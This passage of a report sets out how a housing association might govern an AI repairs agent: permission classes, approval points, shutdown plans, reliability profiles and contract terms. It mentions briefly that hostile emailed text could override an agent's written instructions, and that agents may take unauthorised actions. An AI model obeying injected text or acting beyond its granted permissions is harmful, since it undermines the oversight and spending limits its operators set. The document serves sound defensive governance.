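Expiry rules help only if deletion works. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) tests this with 385 cases, and the four main systems scored between 62.9% and 68.3%. A-Mem, the linked-notes system that did poorly on recall, passed none of the 40 cases labelled "compound fact". The label probably refers to entries that combine several facts, such as "has asthma and works nights". If so, it would be safer to store one fact per entry. The association can run its own check by creating a fictional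 tenant, deleting one fact about her and asking the agent questions whose answers would reveal it.

Buyers also need to know what a memory product does before they install it. Mozilla's *Memory should be sovereign, and measurable* proposes an Agent Memory System Card, a standard document that Mozilla drew up with the Canadian AI institute Mila. Its overview covers six subjects:

- evidence that the memory improves performance at its intended task
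- evidence that information stays out of settings where it does not belong
- ways to inspect, edit and permanently delete entries
- control over what the system remembers
- export of memories to another system
- control over where the data is stored

The card gives no overall score because a research assistant and a health service need different things. Mozilla has published a draft and a filled-in example for a fictional product, and has asked for comments. There is no evidence yet that suppliers will complete the card accurately or that buyers will choose better with it. The association can still use the six headings as questions for a supplier, and ask for test results where the supplier offers only a promise.

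### Which actions to permit

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents' actions into 12 classes, broadly by how hard each action is to reverse. The table applies eight of these classes to repairs, with limits the association might choose.

| Class | Example in the repairs service | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read | Search the job history | Free |
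| A3 Draft | Write a message for an officer to send | Free |
| A5 Write internally | Save a note | Free for preferences; diagnoses need a source |
| A7 Communicate externally | Message a tenant | Standard messages only; an officer approves the rest |
| A8 Make a limited transaction | Book a visit that the association can cancel | Up to £500 per flat in 30 days |
| A9 Move funds | Pay a contractor | Prohibited |
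| A11 Change access | Give itself access to rent accounts | Prohibited |
| A12 Delegate | Create another agent | Prohibited |

The safest way to prevent an agent from taking an action is to withhold the tools it would need. An agent with no payment tool and no bank credentials can't pay a contractor, even if someone emails it instructions to do so. Written instructions not to pay are weaker because hostile text may override them.

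The ranking treats an internal note as reversible, but a note that may be used to justify spending needs stricter rules, as the mistaken note about flat 20 showed.

### Where approval points go

A review pays for itself when:

failure probability × share of failures caught × loss per failure > cost of the review

Suppose 10% of the agent's proposals for major damp treatment are wrong, an officer catches 70% of the wrong ones, and each one that gets through costs £2,000. Each review then saves an average of 0.10 × 0.70 × £2,000 = £140. If it takes £15 of her time, the association should pay for it. If approval becomes routine and she catches only 5% of the wrong proposals, each review saves an average of only £10, which is less than it costs.

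| Job | Failure probability | Share caught | Loss | Value of a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major treatment, careful review | 10% | 70% | £2,000 | £140 |
| Major treatment, routine approval | 10% | 5% | £2,000 | £10 |
| Major treatment, uncertain diagnosis, careful review | 30% | 70% | £2,000 | £420 |
| Ordinary plumber's visit, careful review | 10% | 70% | £60 | £4.20 |

A £15 review of an ordinary visit costs more than it saves, even when the officer is careful. For major treatments, the break-even catch rate is 7.5%. Not reviewing the £60 visits should also help her stay attentive when she reviews the £2,000 treatments, though nobody has measured by how much.

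The formula leaves out the cost of refusing good proposals. If she wrongly refuses 5% of them and each delay costs £40, the value of a review falls by 0.90 × 0.05 × £40 = £1.80. The formula also needs a catch rate, which you can't estimate from a long run of approvals.

Hsu and colleagues suggest measuring the catch rate by planting harmless but wrong proposals, which the software blocks if the reviewer approves them. If the officer catches six of 20 planted errors, the estimated rate is 30% and a review of a major treatment is worth £60. With so few tests, the true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 54%, which puts the value between £24 and £109. Even the lower figure is more than the £15 cost of a review. Staff should know that the tests take place, and the association should use the results to redesign the work, not to punish people.

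### Undoing an action, and testing the agent again

The association should write down how to reverse each permitted action, who does so and by when. A visit may be free to cancel until the evening before. The harness can hold each message for ten minutes so that an officer can stop it, because nobody can unsend it afterwards. To undo a false note, the association needs a record of the later entries and bookings that relied on it. Damp treatment can't be reversed once the contractor has drilled the wall, so the inspection has to come first.

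The association also needs a safe way to switch the agent off. In the repairs service, the agent would stop making bookings, leave existing ones in place, pass its open jobs to an officer and give tenants a telephone number. Staff should rehearse this before launch, because they will hesitate to switch the agent off if doing so would leave 60 tenants without heating.

An organisation should retest an agent after changes as well as on set dates. It should rerun past jobs when the agent gets a new model, a new tool or wider access, when a control is weakened, when the agent makes a serious mistake, and when its memory is consolidated. Hsu and colleagues' two worked examples expire after one month, or sooner if something material changes. They say they don't know which changes require a full retest.

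Financial returns take longer to assess. At the software company, a developer's output rose by only about 12% at first and took around nine months of use to double. A three-month trial could reveal dangerous behaviour and still be too short to show whether the agent pays for itself.

### Reliability profiles

The decisions so far would fill a long policy document, which a bank's regulator or business partner would struggle to compare with another bank's. Hsu and colleagues propose a standard summary for each deployed agent. Mike Hsu formerly headed the main US regulator of national banks, and several of his co-authors work with MLCommons, a non-profit organisation that develops AI benchmarks. Their working draft, dated September 2026, describes the scope of an agent's deployment D as:

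S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

T is the autonomy tier, from T0 for an agent that only makes suggestions to T4 for one that acts within fixed limits without approval. O is the setting where the agent works, A⁺ and A⁻ are its permitted and prohibited actions, and C is the set of controls around it. The profile also includes evidence, minimum conditions the agent must meet, an expiry date and a list of changes that cancel the profile. A high average score can't make up for failing a minimum condition.

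An agent's tier depends on how people supervise it in practice, not on its settings. At T2, a person approves every material action. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help only when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. If the logs show that a T2 reviewer approves everything within seconds and never edits or refuses an action, the agent counts as T3.

Evidence comes in three levels. At level 1 the institution describes the agent, at level 2 it tests the agent, and at level 3 an independent assessor runs the tests. Each of the four parts (tier, setting, actions and controls) gets its own level, and the lowest becomes the headline level. If the housing association had tested its agent's permissions but only described its approval process, the headline level would be 1.

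In the draft's main example, a bank's agent handles payments that have run into problems. It is allowed to read, analyse, draft and write internal notes, but not to move money or contact customers. When the supplier releases a new model, the bank suspends the profile until it has tested the agent again.

The scheme has not been tried on real deployments. Nobody knows whether two assessors would put the same agent in the same tier, which patterns in an approval log show that reviewers were careful, or whether planted errors predict how people handle real ones. The profile also leaves fairness and cybersecurity to other frameworks. Its minimum list of components that identify a deployment includes the model, tools and credentials but omits the contents of the memory store, which also affect what an agent with memory does.

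### Contract terms

Some of these decisions will hold only if the supplier has agreed to them. The law firm Mayer Brown recommends terms for buyers in *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026), including an "authorised action profile" that lists the agent's purpose, the systems it can use, the actions that need approval and the actions it must never take. The table combines that advice with terms the repairs service would need.

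| Subject | Term to ask for | Dispute it would help settle |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Records of tool calls, approvals and messages that let the association reconstruct a job | Who first called the leak an emergency |
| Updates | Notice of changes to the model, tools or memory rules, and time to test before they take effect | Why the agent began treating stains differently |
| Memory export | Every entry with its date, source and links, then deletion of the supplier's copies | Whether the June repair record survives a change of supplier |
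| Responsibility | Duties for each party, and a statement that unauthorised actions breach the contract | Who pays for a call-out that the agent had no permission to order |

Mayer Brown says an ordinary limitation of liability may already cover unauthorised actions, but advises buyers to confirm this. The association should also compare any cap with its possible losses. If the cap is one year's fees of £10,000, it would not cover the full £12,000 cost of six mistaken damp treatments at £2,000 each.

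Export is the hardest term to write because memory products have no common format. *Architecture and Data Model for Persistent Memory in Agentic Systems* (Infantado and Leroux, 2026) describes agents' memory as scattered across suppliers' features, databases, session histories and loose files, and proposes a data model that would not depend on one supplier. The paper is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone can submit to the body that sets internet standards, and it expires in January 2027. Until there is a standard, the association could ask for a trial export before it signs and check whether another system can still link flat 12 to the bath upstairs.

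### Evidence the association would have to gather itself

Large studies support measuring finished work, though all of them concern software. Some experiments also support testing deletion and measuring the share of errors that reviewers catch, because they show that memory systems and people both fail often. The case for narrow permissions rests on long experience in computer security and on incidents such as those of 2026. The retention periods, spending limits and contract terms are based on expert judgement, which may be sound but has not been compared with alternatives.

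Governments are in much the same position. In the OECD's *Governing with agentic AI*, officials from several countries write that agents could bring real value to public services, but that the technology is developing faster than the arrangements needed to keep it safe. The officials had formed a working group to find out what governing with agents should look like in practice, and their views are their own, not the OECD's. People who need a benefit or a licence can't go to another provider, and a social tenant can't easily change landlord. Tenants should therefore be able to reach a person about a repair, however well the agent performs on average.

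The association could produce better evidence by introducing the agent first in some randomly chosen blocks and comparing them with the rest. To detect a fall from 10% to 7% in the share of leaks that return, it would need about 1,350 leaks in each group, and more if leaks in the same block tend to share a cause. With 200 leaks a month split evenly between the groups, that would take over a year, and the supplier would probably replace the model at least once in that time.
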